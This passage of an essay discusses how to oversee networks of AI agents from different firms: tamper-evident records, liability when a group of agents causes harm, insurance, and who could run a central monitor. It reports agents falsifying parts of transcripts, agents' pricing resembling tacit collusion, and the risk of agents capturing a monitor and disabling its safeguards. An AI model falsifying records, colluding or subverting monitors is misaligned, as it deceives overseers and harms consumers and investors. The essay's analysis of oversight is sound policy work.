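Records from several firms would show more, as with Enron's loop in California. In the financial-report example, an investigator would have to match A's tasks with B's and find out whether B had passed any of the work to a fifth agent. If B's firm had not recorded the link between the two tasks, the investigator could not trace the work any further.

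To stop firms from altering old records, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a chain in which each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. But this doesn't help if an entry was false when it was written. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Its data also missed a small fraction of the communication and activity.

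Sharing records in real time would create another problem, because competing firms' agents could respond immediately to each other's prices and offers, as the German stations did. Firms should therefore send detailed records only to an overseer, or release them only after a delay.

### Who pays when a group causes harm

Suppose the four agents produce a report with a false profit figure, and an investor loses money. B found an outdated filing, C read it correctly, D calculated the trend correctly, and A didn't check the date, so each owner can blame someone else.

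Tomašev and colleagues suggest learning from company law, which holds a firm responsible for what its employees do together. The comparison is incomplete because, unlike a company, four agents that worked together for ten minutes have no registered address or assets that a court can seize.

A simpler rule would make the owner of A, the integrator, responsible for the whole report. The investor would know whom to sue, and A's owner would have a reason to choose careful suppliers. The rule would work less well if the agents found each other and no single agent was in charge. The law could instead let the investor recover the full loss from any of the four owners, who would then divide it among themselves. They would all have a reason to keep good records. But large firms might deal only with a few partners they knew, which would shut out smaller firms.

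Insurance could spread the cost of failures, and insurers could refuse to cover agents without proper controls. But insurers would need records of past failures to set their prices, and those records barely exist for groups of agents from different firms.

Liability also requires a legal wrong. The German drivers paid more although no one broke an agreement or gave false information. Clark and Ershov discuss proposals to regulate pricing rules, and suggest that authorities could test software in simulated markets before firms use it. A program that immediately punished every price cut would fail such a test. They note that the software's pricing rules are written in its code. An agent built on a language model would not have its pricing rules in code, so a regulator would have to rely more on the simulations. The regulator would also have to test several firms' agents together, because a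 program that looks competitive by itself may behave differently against a fast rival.

### Who could see the whole network?

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes a central control layer that oversees every interaction, enforces policies and keeps records. It gives examples from medicine, finance and industry. One organisation could build such a layer for its own agents, but rival firms would have to agree on who runs it.

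Without a hub, a monitor of OpenAI's 1,200 agents would have had 719,400 possible pairs to watch. Ruan cites an analysis of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that counted about 90,700 active agents in three weeks, enough for more than 4 billion pairs.

Even when all the traffic is in one place, someone has to understand it. Reading OpenAI's 70,000 messages and files at one per minute would take a person 29 forty-hour weeks. Three researchers working for METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A permanent monitor would face the same problem every day, and the AI systems that helped it might share the weaknesses of the agents they watched.

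The hub's operator would also learn firms' plans and customers, and could favour some agents over others. Several organisations could try to take on the job, but each has a drawback:

- **A large AI or cloud company** already has the staff and computers, but it competes with many of the firms it would watch.
- **A government** can demand records and punish firms that withhold them, but it could use the same records to monitor its citizens or help its own companies.
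- **The groups that maintain the protocols** know the technology, but they write standards and do not receive the traffic.
- **An independent evaluator** has less reason to favour one firm, but may depend on companies to let it in.

METR's work shows how far that dependence can go. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI chose to give it access and could remove non-public information from its report. METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its drafting decisions. To study agents with four different owners, METR would have needed an invitation from each owner.

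Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture a central monitor and disable its safeguards or turn them against others. They recommend several independent overseers but leave open how to keep them accountable. Ruan would divide the power to make rules, carry out tasks and judge results among three separate branches. All three would run on systems that Ruan's foundation designed, so they could still share one point of failure.

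Governments could divide the monitoring in a similar way without using a common platform. Firms would keep the contents of their agents' messages and send one body only a list of which agents dealt with each other, when, and how much data passed between them. That body could look for unusual groups of agents, but it would need a court's permission to read the messages. A different body would have the power to stop agents, so that neither could both see everything and act on it alone.

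The arrangement would still reveal who does business with whom, and it would miss cases like the German petrol stations, where a competition authority would need to study the prices. It would also be slow. More than 50 of OpenAI's agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later. An automatic halt could take effect sooner, but someone would have to decide how many honest firms' agents it is allowed to stop by mistake.
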